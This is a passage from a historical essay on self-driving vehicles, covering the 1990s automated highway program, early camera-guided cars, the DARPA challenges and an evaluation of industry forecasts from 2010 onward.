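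The forecasts made at the event were fairly vague. James Rillings, the consortium's program manager, said many of the technologies were "road ready" (National Automated Highway System Consortium, *NAHSC*, 1997). Rodney Slater, the Secretary of Transportation, said people could enjoy them "as we purchase cars over the next decade". He was right about some of the components. *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* (Cheon, 2003) noted that by 2003 carmakers were beginning to offer collision warnings on luxury models. The Associated Press reported a firmer date, a prototype highway by 2002. This matched the official schedule, but the schedule depended on the consortium choosing a design, which it never did.

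### Mixed traffic, cooperating cars or dedicated lanes

The consortium considered three broad designs. Independent cars would rely on their own sensors and share lanes with ordinary traffic. Cooperating cars would also exchange information by radio to coordinate braking and lane changes. The most ambitious design added lanes reserved for automated cars, with equipment in or beside the road. Cooperating cars could in principle use ordinary or reserved lanes, but large gains in traffic capacity required keeping ordinary cars out.

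Supporters usually claimed that dedicated lanes would carry two to three times as many cars as lanes with manual driving. The spacing of the Berkeley platoon explains such a figure. Eight five-meter cars, seven gaps of 6.5 meters and a safe distance of 60 meters to the next platoon take up about 145 meters of lane. At 65 miles per hour, around 720 such platoons could pass in an hour, or roughly 5,700 cars. California PATH subtracted 25 percent to allow for cars entering and leaving, which gives 4,300 cars an hour, compared with about 2,000 under manual driving.

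The deduction for entering and leaving is the least certain part of this calculation. The San Diego lanes had no intermediate ramps, so the demonstration could not test it. The consortium's computer models, which produced the figures in the table, did not include intermediate ramps or trucks.

| Design | Cars per lane per hour in the models | Who would mainly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 2,200 | No new cost |
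| Independent cars in mixed traffic | Little gain | Car buyers |
| Automated cars on dedicated lanes, without platoons | 1,500 to 5,000 | Highway agencies for the lanes, buyers for the cars |
| Platoons on dedicated lanes | 2,300 to 11,000 | Highway agencies for the lanes, buyers for the cars |

Independent cars would have cost governments very little, but each buyer would have had to pay for a full set of sensors. Dedicated lanes shifted much of the cost to highway agencies. The consortium thought that a dedicated lane would cost about as much to build as a carpool lane. It could still be a good investment in a crowded city, where Thorpe and colleagues put the price of a new lane at up to $100 million a mile. If one automated lane carried as much traffic as two ordinary lanes, the agency could avoid building a second lane.

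An automated lane, like the guide wire before it, would help only once enough cars could use it. Take a freeway with four lanes in each direction, each carrying 2,000 cars an hour. If the state converts one lane, the other three can carry only 6,000 of the 8,000 cars, so congestion gets worse unless at least a quarter of the cars have the equipment. With 4,300 cars an hour in the automated lane, the freeway would carry 10,300, a gain of 29 percent, but no state could expect that many in the early years. Building an extra lane avoids the initial loss, but then the state has paid for a lane that is nearly empty.

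Location also influenced which design people preferred. Berkeley was in a congested region with wide freeways, where fitting more cars into a lane was valuable. Carnegie Mellon was in western Pennsylvania, where few expressways were congested and crashes were a bigger concern than congestion. The United States had about four million miles of road but only 100,000 miles of limited-access highway, so a safety system that needed special lanes would miss most of the network. Urban Interstates carried nearly 15 percent of the country's traffic but had only 5 percent of its fatal crashes. Automating those roads perfectly would have prevented at most one fatal crash in twenty, unless it drew traffic away from more dangerous roads.

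Thorpe and colleagues thought each design had its niche. Dedicated lanes made the engineering easier in some ways because they kept out obstacles and human drivers, but building them was harder for society. Independent cars could go on sale one at a time, though they had to handle everything on the road. They suggested selling the independent technology first, as driver assistance, and adding platoon lanes where enough cars were equipped. This was probably the most workable plan anyone offered, but it was a sequence of systems rather than the single specification the department had ordered.

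The consortium's research did not settle the choice between dedicated lanes and mixed traffic either. Its models favored dedicated lanes, and it expected little gain from mixed traffic, but it was reluctant to drop mixed traffic because state officials disliked dedicated lanes. At a workshop in Minneapolis in September 1996, held to begin narrowing the options, participants were more interested in whether automated highways were worthwhile at all. The consortium's members had also invested in different designs. *Mixed Traffic and Automated Highways* (Thorpe, 1997) explains that much of Carnegie Mellon's work concerned whether automated cars could drive safely among ordinary ones. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were therefore unlikely to agree quickly to abandon one of their designs.

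### The 1998 review

In 1997 the US Department of Transportation asked the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Research Council, to review the program. The review committee first met at the San Diego demonstration. Its members disagreed about whether automated highways might eventually work, but they agreed that choosing a national design within seven years had never been realistic.

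The committee thought the demonstration had diverted effort from this choice. The consortium designed the event "more to display, rather than assess" what the technology could do. The event took about 15 percent of the consortium's spending over three years, during which federal funding twice fell short of the plan. It also occupied the staff when they were supposed to be studying costs, liability and public acceptance. The committee still saw value in the preparations, which had involved thousands of miles of automated driving, and urged the department to have someone examine the results.

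More fundamentally, the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge them. The committee found that the consortium's work tended to emphasize favorable findings. For example, the consortium reported that experts at a land-use workshop had concluded that automated highways would have minimal effects, but the committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. The committee was also unconvinced by the claim that liability issues would be much the same as on conventional roads. The department was in an awkward position too, because it both belonged to the consortium and oversaw it.

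The consensus rules made it hard to change course. Membership was fixed, and the members' budgets had been set in advance. When the department's priorities changed in 1997, the consortium responded slowly and somewhat reluctantly. It eventually postponed choosing a design and looked for early uses such as snowplows, express buses and truck convoys.

The consortium consulted state and local officials, many of whom doubted they could justify lanes reserved for automated cars. They worried about the expense, and about the politics of giving road space to people who could afford the equipment. Environmentalists and planners feared more driving and more sprawl, while carmakers and insurers wanted to know who would be liable. The consortium heard these objections through its own outreach but spent most of its effort on the technology.

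The review is limited as evidence because the department paid for it and had signaled a change of direction before the committee met. The committee also said it could not assess the technical findings comprehensively. But its main criticisms, which rest on the consortium's structure and documents, are persuasive. Better cars would not have made the states more willing to pay for lanes, and a consortium of interested parties was poorly placed to tell Congress that the goal was wrong.

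### The turn to driver assistance

The department was already preparing to leave the program when the San Diego demonstration took place. It had begun to reconsider the program in late 1996. In the spring of 1997 it told the consortium that it planned to concentrate on technologies closer to market, and its proposed transportation bill did not explicitly provide for continuing the consortium's funding. GAO (1997), the audit office of Congress, reported on the proposed changes in June.

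In December 1997 the department announced that it would withdraw all financial support by the end of September 1998. It cited new priorities and a shortage of money, because the 1991 act had expired and Congress had extended it only temporarily. The shortage probably affected the timing more than the decision.

The Intelligent Vehicle Initiative replaced the automated highway program and supported systems that warn a driver of danger or briefly take control to avoid a crash. Federal safety officials estimated that systems to prevent rear-end, lane-change and road-departure crashes could together avoid one crash in six, or about 1.2 million a year. Such systems could help on any road, and each buyer would benefit without waiting for a highway agency or other buyers to act. They also left the driver responsible for the car, which avoided many of the questions that full automation raised.

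Supporters of automated highways thought this was too modest. Thorpe and colleagues said the program had been on schedule and within budget, and argued that driver warnings would achieve only limited results. Warnings would also do little to fit more cars into a lane. In *Automated Highways in the US* (1998), General Motors engineers Fruechte, Briggs and Shillingford still considered congestion and crashes serious enough to justify looking at "sweeping solutions".

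Steven Shladover of the PATH program was the most persistent advocate. According to Cheon, Shladover and others doubted that a gradual approach would lead to automated highways, because many drivers would not buy the basic equipment. They wanted to convert at least one lane of a regional highway, so that the first users would get the full benefit, and to start with government vehicles and buses, so that some equipped vehicles would be in the lane on opening day. Shladover also argued that a complete system could be ready before some of the more advanced individual technologies. This is plausible, because a car in a protected lane does not have to interpret everything around it. Opponents argued that the public should not pay for a lane that only a few, mostly affluent drivers could use, and that even those drivers might not equip their cars for one corridor.

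The committee agreed with the supporters on several points. It called the creation of the consortium "bold and innovative", accepted that more highway capacity was needed, and thought the consortium's methods for comparing designs could be useful later. It also recommended long-term research on communication between cars and between cars and roads. TR News also described partnerships between government and industry as promising, since the two had traditionally worked on roads and vehicles separately.

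In time Shladover himself moved toward a gradual plan. Shladover (2000), in *Progressive Deployment Steps Leading Toward an Automated Highway System*, called the lack of a convincing deployment strategy the most serious challenge to the credibility of highway automation. He proposed starting with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, then adding communication between cars, and later protected lanes. Carmakers could sell adaptive cruise control by themselves and add radios if they agreed on a standard, but protected lanes needed a highway agency willing to build them. Shladover later wrote, in *An Automated Highway System as the Platform for Defining Fault-Tolerant Automotive Architectures*, that automated highways had "yet to advance beyond the test track into public service".

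## Cars that carried their own sensors, 1986–2007

In the mid-1980s the carmaker Daimler-Benz was preparing Prometheus, a large European research program on road traffic. One proposal was to steer cars by cables buried in the lanes. Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, argued for cameras instead. He recalls in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015) objecting that a cable would confine a car to its lane much as rails confine a train. A camera could also detect obstacles, and could let a car change lanes or take a fork without new equipment in the road.

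Cameras also freed highway departments and car buyers from waiting for each other to act. Roads already have lane markings, signs and reflecting posts for human drivers, and a camera can use them too. Vision systems would therefore need no additional roadside installations, as Dickmanns pointed out in *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* (1986), and owners could adopt them gradually, in mixed traffic.

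But the software's task was now much harder. A guide wire's signal indicates only the car's distance from the middle of the lane. Even a small video image contains more than 50,000 brightness values, and software has to work out several times a second which of them belong to the road, a truck, a shadow or a child. A car on ordinary roads has to recognize the children and animals that the designers of an automated highway could plan to keep out with barriers.

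In the same paper, Dickmanns sorted roads by what a vision system might encounter on them, and he suggested starting with the easiest.

| Road | What the system has to deal with |
|---|---|
| Autobahn | Well-marked lanes, gentle curves, no crossings, and only motor vehicles that can keep up a minimum speed |
| Long-distance state road | Good markings, but some crossings and traffic lights |
| City or village street | Pedestrians, cyclists and cars close together, erratic movements, improvised signs |
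| Rural road | Often no markings, any kind of vehicle, animal or obstacle, and a surface that may be impassable |

He concluded that the limiting factor was the complexity of the scene rather than speed. This makes demonstrations easy to misjudge, because a car steering itself at 80 miles per hour on a motorway looks more impressive than one passing a school at 15, even though the motorway is easier for the software.

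### How a van followed the Autobahn

Dickmanns's group bought a five-ton van in 1984 and fitted it with cameras, a generator and racks of computers. The microprocessors of the time could not evaluate whole video images as fast as they arrived, and most other groups needed many seconds or even minutes for each image. The Munich group reduced the work by predicting what the camera would see:

1. The software keeps an estimate of the road's shape and of the van's position and motion in its lane.
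2. From this estimate it predicts where the lane markings should appear in the next image.
3. It searches for edges only in small squares around those places, each 32 pixels by 32.
4. It uses the difference between the predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate, and then discards the image.

German engineers build high-speed roads from curves that tighten or straighten at a steady rate, so two numbers are enough to describe the road just ahead:

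C(l) = C₀ + C₁l

Here C is the curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend), l is the distance ahead, C₀ is the curvature at the van and C₁ is the rate at which curvature changes with distance. On a gentle bend, the lane shifts sideways by about C₀l²/2 + C₁l³/6. If the radius is a constant 500 meters, the lane 30 meters ahead is 0.9 meters to one side, so the software can search for it in roughly the right place. At 67 miles per hour and ten images a second, the van moves three meters between images. Each piece of road therefore appears in about eight images before the van reaches it, giving the software several chances to correct a mistake.

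In 1987 the director of the regional Autobahn authority offered the group more than 20 kilometers of new motorway that had not opened because a bridge was late. The van controlled its own steering and speed there at up to 60 miles per hour, its top speed. Because the road was empty, the run showed that a computer could follow a lane by camera, but not that it could deal with traffic. In 1988 a Daimler-Benz bus with the same vision system, traveling at 25 miles per hour on a test track, stopped for a garbage can.

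Dickmanns's *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (2002) credits the 1987 result on an empty Autobahn with persuading the Prometheus program to adopt computer vision and drop its plans for buried wires. Thirty years after the demonstration outside Lincoln, Europe's carmakers had largely stopped waiting for roads with built-in guidance.

### Prometheus and the drive to Denmark

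Prometheus ran from 1987 to 1994 and involved more than a dozen carmakers and about five times as many universities. In the second part of his 2015 review, Dickmanns writes that senior managers in the industry did not accept vision-based autonomous driving as an official goal until 1991. That year, at a Fiat test site near Turin, a Daimler-Benz van followed another car at up to 37 miles per hour and stopped when the car did.

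The final demonstration took place in autumn 1994 on a three-lane motorway near Paris, in ordinary traffic and with guests on board. Two Mercedes sedans drove at up to the French limit of 130 kilometers per hour (81 miles per hour). Each had cameras facing forward and backward, and the Munich group's car had about 60 small processors. The software identified other vehicles mainly by the dark area underneath them. It could follow several at once and estimate their distance from how their images changed as the car moved.

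A safety driver still had to approve every lane change by setting the turn signal. Dickmanns describes one run in which the car requested a lane change to pass a bus, the driver approved it, and the bus then began to pull out too. The car eased off and followed the bus into the middle lane. When the next lane was free, it requested another lane change and passed. The car's response to the unexpected move was impressive, although the bus was a large vehicle on a road with few other kinds of object.

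The cars worked only in favorable light and surroundings. Doctoral students had worked on getting the vision system to recognize moving people, but the computers were too slow to do it while driving. City traffic was "not yet amenable to autonomous driving", according to Dickmanns's *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* (1997), because of its complexity and the computing power needed to handle it. The experimental vision system also cost more than the Mercedes that carried it.

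In November 1995 the Munich group drove its sedan to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark, to collect statistics over a long distance. The car controlled steering and speed for more than 1,600 kilometers (1,000 miles), and it handled about 95 percent of the distance it attempted without human support. Its longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 kilometers. According to the project page *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, it made more than 400 lane changes. The safety driver had to initiate each one because the new version of the system did not monitor the road behind the car.

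On one empty stretch, the car reached almost 180 kilometers per hour (112 miles per hour). At that speed, a car needs more than 150 meters to stop even with hard braking, but the group's vision system could track other vehicles only to about 100 meters. The safety driver therefore had to watch for distant obstacles. Afterward, the group wanted a viewing range of 250 to 300 meters.

Construction sites caused many of the interruptions. German road crews paint temporary yellow lines over the white ones, and the two look the same in a black-and-white image. Low sun, dark tunnels and strong shadows also caused problems. Cars that cut in close ahead were another problem, because the automated car's hood hid the place where their wheels touched the road, and the software needed to see that place to judge distance.

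These were ordinary events on a motorway, and each seemed to have a technical remedy, such as a color camera or a wider view. The remedies would have added cost and would not have settled who was liable for a crash. Dickmanns wrote in 2002 that, with liability unsettled, all the carmakers had turned to systems that assist a driver. By then truck buyers could get a camera that warned the driver when the truck drifted out of its lane, and Mercedes offered adaptive cruise control based on radar. The carmakers had chosen radar because vision was not yet reliable enough in all light and weather.

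### No Hands Across America

Carnegie Mellon's best-known trial was cheaper and simpler. In July 1995 researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took a 1990 Pontiac minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego, a trip they called No Hands Across America. They built the system in about four months for less than $20,000, according to Crowe and Jochem's *Back to the Future* (2015), and sold T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels.

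A camera below the rearview mirror sent images to a single portable computer, which turned the steering wheel with an electric motor. The software, RALPH, found the lane from features running along the road, much as Carnegie Mellon University's San Diego cars did two years later. Where the paint had worn away, RALPH could use ruts, discolored pavement or even the position of the car ahead, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

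The two men worked the throttle and brake the whole way, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. They also had to watch for other cars, pedestrians and debris, because RALPH only kept the van in its lane. They took the wheel on newly paved roads without markings, and when shadows or a low sun interfered with the software. The van had no digital map, and it used satellite positioning only to measure its speed.

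### What 98 percent leaves out

Carnegie Mellon reported that the computer had steered 98 percent of the way. Jochem's exact count is 2,797 of 2,849 miles, which leaves 52 miles steered by hand. At 60 miles per hour, driving those miles would take 52 minutes, which sounds like very little in a week of driving.

But the same 52 miles could come from very different trips:

| Length of each takeover | Number of takeovers | Average distance from one to the next |
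|---|---|---|
| 52 miles | 1 | Does not apply |
| 1 mile | 52 | 55 miles |
| 0.1 mile (6 seconds) | 520 | 5.5 miles |
| 88 feet (1 second) | 3,120 | 0.9 miles |

All four trips would score 98.2 percent, but passengers could sleep through nearly all of the first, while someone would have to take the wheel about once a minute in the last.

The average distance between interruptions can also mislead, because a driver cannot use it to decide when it is safe to look away. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote in Robohub's *Delphi completes trans-continental drive, and Hyundai goes big* (2015) that Dickmanns's system dropped out every 10 kilometers or so on its long drive, which would be about 160 times between Munich and Odense. Yet five of the uninterrupted stretches were longer than 100 kilometers, so interruptions on the rest of the route must have come about every seven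 kilometers.

The share of the distance driven by the computer also doesn't measure how much warning the driver gets before taking over. Drivers can learn of a construction site from a sign well in advance, and they can expect trouble when heading into a sunset, but a car that cuts in leaves them a second or two. The difference is small for an attentive safety driver, but a single interruption without warning could be fatal for someone reading or asleep, even if the computer had driven 99.99 percent of the trip.

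The share also depends on the safety driver's caution, and a bolder driver would have produced a higher one with the same car. On the way to Denmark, the driver took over briefly at more than 170 kilometers per hour, and Dickmanns suspects that he did not trust the cameras to see far enough.

Finally, the figure depends on what counts as driving. For No Hands Across America, it would be zero if it included only the miles on which the computer worked the pedals as well as the wheel. In 2015 the supplier Delphi sent a car with ten radars and six laser sensors across the country, and the car drove itself for 99 percent of the 3,400 miles. The two trips' percentages differ by less than one point, although they were 20 years apart and Delphi's car controlled its own speed as well as its steering.

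Templeton prefers to compare the share of the driving that the car could not do. By that measure, a car that handles 99 percent is five times better than one that handles 95 percent. He adds that a failure matters much less if the car detects that it is in trouble and stops or asks for help. This is probably the most important point about these trials, because a driverless car has to detect the problems that the cars of 1995 could leave to a person.

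### Two desert races

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest with nobody aboard. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about seven miles. In October 2005 DARPA held a second race, over 132 miles, and five of the 23 starters finished. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles per hour. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles were close behind.

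DARPA gave each team a computer file listing the route as a series of GPS coordinates, with speed limits. The vehicles did not have to choose a route, but they had to stay on the track and avoid rocks, posts and drops between the points. Stanley scanned the ground ahead with lasers to find where it was flat enough to drive. Its software then searched the camera image for similar-looking ground farther away. DARPA's staff followed the vehicles and could stop them by radio, but nobody could steer them.

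The improvement within 19 months showed that the 2004 failures did not reflect a basic limit of the technology. Concluding from them that driverless vehicles were hopeless would have been as wrong as concluding in 1995 that they were 98 percent finished. Weber attributes the improvement to better software for following roads and avoiding collisions, improved radar and lasers, and good mapping. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because several teams succeeded with similar equipment.

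Unlike the motorway drives, the race showed that vehicles could drive for hours without a person to rescue them, and the finishers drove 100 percent of the course themselves. But the course was closed to ordinary traffic, pedestrians and cyclists. A vehicle in the desert can treat every obstacle in much the same way, because it only has to go around a rock. To pass a child at the roadside safely, it has to recognize the child and allow for what she may do next. Also, 18 of the 23 vehicles failed to finish, a rate that is acceptable in a contest that needs only one winner but not on public roads.

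### The Urban Challenge

DARPA's third contest, in November 2007, added traffic. Eleven vehicles drove themselves around the streets of a former air force base in California, alongside one another and dozens of cars with human drivers. They had to obey traffic law, take turns at four-way stops, merge, pass and park. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. Most of the successful teams used a new spinning laser sensor from the loudspeaker maker Velodyne, which measured distances in every direction to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

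The mock city was a large advance on the desert because the software had to predict what other moving vehicles would do. But it had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights, and the teams received a digital map of the roads. The human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the streets with robots. The course still lacked most of the difficulties of city streets that Dickmanns had listed in 1986.

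In these trials before 2008, cars drove in real traffic only with a person ready to help, and they drove without one only on courses closed to the public. A robotaxi service has to operate in real traffic without such a person.

### What the teams expected

According to Weber, the hope behind the DARPA contests was that a third of military vehicles would drive themselves by 2015, which did not happen. But the entrants had good reason to think the technology was ready for serious development, and Google soon hired several of them. Weber says their next task, which he calls the hard work, was to turn raw capabilities into a system polished enough to carry passengers safely.

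The researchers of the 1990s were more cautious. Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. He thought that forecast was not far off, and estimated that commercial vehicles were another five or ten years away. The first public driverless taxis arrived in 2020, five years after the end of the original range. If he remembered the forecast correctly, it was fairly good by the standards of the field, though less so for anyone who took it to mean a car they could own.

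Dickmanns's forecasts became more cautious as his cars improved. In 1986, before his van had driven on the Autobahn by itself, he thought the introduction of autonomous guidance was one or two decades away. In 2002, after his cars had covered thousands of miles in traffic, he expected machines to match the average human driver in "a few decades". The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because in 1986 he envisaged a driver who could still take over. In 2002 he also published a road map, compiled from industry sources, that placed fully autonomous vehicles beyond 2010 with a question mark. He was reasonably sure of the order of the steps but warned that the dates might be well off. He thought the next generation should decide whether such cars should ever be on the road, and he expected the decision to depend on accident statistics.

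## Dated promises and how they turned out, 2009–2026

Google started its self-driving car project in early 2009. Co-founder Larry Page challenged the engineers to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, according to VentureBeat. He and Sergey Brin, the other co-founder, also asked that the cars drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each without human intervention. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) says the team finished its first route in December 2009 and its last in mid-2010.

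Waymo's account mentions no limit on attempts, and being able to retry would have made the ten routes easier than they sound. A car that needs help once every 100 miles on average has a 37 percent chance of finishing a 100-mile route without any, so it would need about three tries per route. A car that needs help every 50 miles would need about seven. The result was still an advance on 1995, when Dickmanns's car once went about 100 miles without help, because that was on a motorway and Google's routes ran through the Bay Area, Los Angeles and the mountains around Lake Tahoe.

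Google announced its self-driving car project in October 2010, when the cars had covered 140,000 miles. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat and an engineer beside him watched the software, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reported that Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford roboticist behind the project, put deployment more than eight years away. Thrun probably knew more about the technology than anyone else, and his forecast was one of the most accurate made about it.

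### Supervised rides and one ride alone

On September 25, 2012, California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode in a Google Prius to the company's headquarters, where he signed a law allowing self-driving cars on the state's roads. A Google engineer, Chris Urmson, sat in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal (2012), but The Day's *Google’s Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (2012) reported that no one was driving and that Brown got out with "a look of utter amazement". The new law required a person at the wheel during tests.

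When asked who would get the ticket if a self-driving car ran a red light, Brown guessed the owner and said this would be "the easiest thing to work out", WGBH (2012) reported. But the carmakers' trade association thought California was moving too quickly and should settle liability first, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012).

Brown's ride was good evidence that the car could handle that trip, but it didn't show how often Urmson had to step in on other days. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's faultless ride in 2013 had the same limitation. Outsiders had also done little testing. Google's cars had driven more than a million kilometers before California's testing rules took effect in 2014, but a government body had tested them on open roads only once, in Nevada in May 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S.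 State Self-Driving Test*.

Google's best-known passenger was Steve Mahan, who is legally blind. In 2012, Google filmed him riding in the driver's seat of a Prius with a police escort. MarTech's *Blind Man Is First “Driver” Of Google’s Self-Driving Car* explains that the local police considered the trip legal because a licensed driver in the passenger seat could stop the car. Mahan rode again in 2014, in a closed parking lot.

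On October 20, 2015, Mahan rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in a small prototype car with no steering wheel. Waymo (2023), which gives the date, calls him the first person to ride in a fully autonomous vehicle. The car handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a stroller, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). Bailiwick Express (2016) reported that Google had spent six months analyzing the technology before it allowed the ride.

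On Mahan's ride, the car drove in ordinary traffic without a safety driver, while earlier demonstrations had done only one or the other. But it was a single ride on a sunny morning, in a neighborhood Google had chosen. Over the following year Google's fleet drove another million miles, with test drivers aboard. A driverless service did not open to the public until 2020, five years after Mahan's ride.

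By October 2016 Google's cars had driven two million automated miles, 90 percent of them on city streets, according to Fortune (2016). In December the project became a separate company, Waymo. By then much of the car industry had announced its own deployment dates.

### Thirteen forecasts

The table lists 13 public forecasts from companies, an official and researchers. Nine come from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that cites the original announcement, interview or press report for each entry. Brin's comes from Mountain View Voice (2012), Thrun's from Robohub, and the last two from Brooks. "Missed" means the due date passed before the claim came true.

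| Speaker and date | Claim | Where | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun, Google, October 2010 | Deployment is more than eight years away | Press reports | Not before late 2018 | Correct: public driverless taxis began in 2020 |
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People will be able to "experience this" within a number of years you can "count on one hand" | Signing of California's law | 2017 | Too vague to score |
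| Andy Palmer, Nissan, August 2013 | Nissan will sell fully autonomous cars that can drive in city traffic | Company announcement | 2020 | Missed |
| Stefan Moser, Audi, October 2014 | The next A8 sedan will drive itself with full autonomy | Motoring press | 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2014 | You could "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | Press report | 2019–2020, plus two or three years for approval | Missed |
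| Elon Musk, Tesla, September 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla will be ready, with approval one to three years later | Danish newspaper interview | 2018, approval by 2021 | Missed |
| US Secretary of Transportation, September 2015 | Driverless cars will be in use all over the world | Frankfurt auto show | 2025 | Missed as worded: taxis ran in some cities |
| Andrew Ng, Baidu, January 2016 | Large numbers will be on the road in three years, with mass production in full swing by 2021 | Online interview | 2019 and 2021 | Missed |
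| Richard Holman, General Motors, May 2016 | Most of the industry thinks self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020 or sooner | Detroit conference | 2020 | Met narrowly: one public taxi service |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ford will offer fleets a self-driving vehicle without steering wheel or pedals | Company announcement | 2021 | Missed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, October 2017 | Fully autonomous cars will be driving on public roads within four years | Press report | 2021 | Met narrowly, as above |
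| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | His blog | Not before 2032 | Disputed: Waymo offers something close |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | A million autonomous Tesla taxis will be on the road | Investor event | End of 2020 | Missed: there were none |

Eight of the 13 promises are clear misses. Two, from General Motors and Nvidia, came narrowly true. They concerned cars on the road in general, so a single taxi service run by another company was enough to fulfill them. Companies did much worse when they described their own product in detail. Nissan said its car would handle city traffic and Ford said its vehicle would have no pedals, so both forecasts are easy to judge.

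Brin's forecast is harder to judge because reporters at the same ceremony gave different dates. Mountain View Voice reported that he expected Google employees to use the cars within a year and the general public "several years after that". Driverless Future took his remarks as a plan to have the cars on the market by 2018. MPR News reported that he predicted commercial availability within a decade, or by 2022. The 2018 date was wrong. The 2022 date was right if a taxi ride in one metropolitan area counts as commercial availability, but not if Brin meant a car that people could buy.

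Musk's forecasts changed little after each miss. In 2014 he thought a car its owner could sleep in was five or six years away. Eleven months later he expected full autonomy in about three years, and in 2019 he expected a million driverless taxis by the end of the following year. According to Brooks, Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, then in November spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. Brooks also reports that Musk wanted to expand to six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and that his taxi service reached none of them.

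### Brooks's count of missed forecasts

Brooks publishes the best-known tally of these forecasts. In 2017 he copied a list of predictions by industry leaders from the Driverless Future site, and he has reviewed it every January since 2019. In January 2026 the list had 20 forecasts, 18 of them due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counted none of the 18 as met, either on time or late. The exact total is not very reliable, because Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, gave it as 23, with 17 due and none met.

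By Brooks's strict definition, a car does not drive itself if it can call on a person in an office, even one who only advises it. He says companies do not publish how often their cars do this, but that people believe it is every few miles. By that definition, neither Waymo nor its former rival Cruise has ever run a driverless taxi.

Brooks's rule is stricter than SAE International's, which allows remote assistance at Level 4. His economic reason for it is sensible, since removing the driver was meant to save the driver's wages, and remote staff use up part of the saving. But it is a weaker argument about whether the car can drive.

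A looser rule that allows remote assistance and counts any company's taxis changes the count less than one might expect. Driverless Future's page lists 26 forecasts, 23 of which were due by the end of 2025. Under the looser rule, the General Motors and Nvidia forecasts come true, and perhaps five more become arguable. One of these is from Ford's head of product development, Raj Nair, who expected Level 4 vehicles to "hit the market" by 2020 but didn't say whose they would be. Another is from Toyota, which promised "autonomous highway driving" by 2020 but may have meant something close to driver assistance.

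Even under a generous rule, then, at least 16 of the 23 promises were missed. Most of these misses had little to do with remote staff. Audi, BMW, Ford, Nissan and Tesla promised vehicles of their own that did not appear on time, with or without remote help. Brooks's "none" is therefore harsh, but it would be fair to say that very few of the promises were kept.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

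In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", years earlier than he had predicted.

Brooks did not mark the forecast as wrong. That same month he introduced a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something that looks like the predicted event has happened but people still do part of the work. In mid-2026 he was still using taxi services as an example.

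Brooks gives two reasons for not counting Waymo's service as the one he forecast. The first is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door, which is a fair objection because his forecast specified arbitrary stops. The second is that Waymo uses remote staff, but his wording on this has shifted. In January 2019 he said "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". By 2022 he said it had meant that nobody at a company office was in the loop. Waymo's staff advise the car without operating it, so the service would fail the 2022 test but arguably pass the 2019 one. A passenger who compared the 2018 forecast with a ride in 2025 would probably say that Brooks had been about seven years too pessimistic.

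Many of his forecasts also say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they stay correct if it never happens. Brooks said a freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. No such lane appeared, so he was technically right, but he admits that he was too optimistic because he had expected such lanes to be the route to automation. He also asks whether he deserves credit for predicting the absence of something nobody was working on.

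He has done better on the speed of expansion. He predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. At the start of 2026 Waymo served five metropolitan areas and planned to add five more that year, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Critics can also be careless about old promises. In his 2022 scorecard, Brooks repeats a claim from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama* that General Motors used the 1939 World's Fair to promise autonomous vehicles by 1960. But the company's exhibit was an artistic vision in which the cars still had drivers, so counting it as a broken promise makes the industry's record look worse than it was.

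Steven Shladover wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that a car able to drive itself in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. Today's driverless taxis do not contradict him, because they work only in limited areas, but ten years is too little time to judge a forecast of almost sixty. The exact year also deserves some suspicion, since no evidence available in 2016 could distinguish 2075 from 2050. Shladover had also spent decades advocating automated highways, where the road helps cars drive, and pessimism about unaided cars supports that argument.

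A more recent pessimist shows his calculations. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, estimates when cars will have enough computing power to plan around about 50 moving objects at once. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, assumes that this takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, that a car's computer managed 10¹³ in 2024, and that the figure doubles every two and a half years. The wait in years is then

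t = 2.5 × log₂(10¹⁶ / 10¹³) ≈ 25

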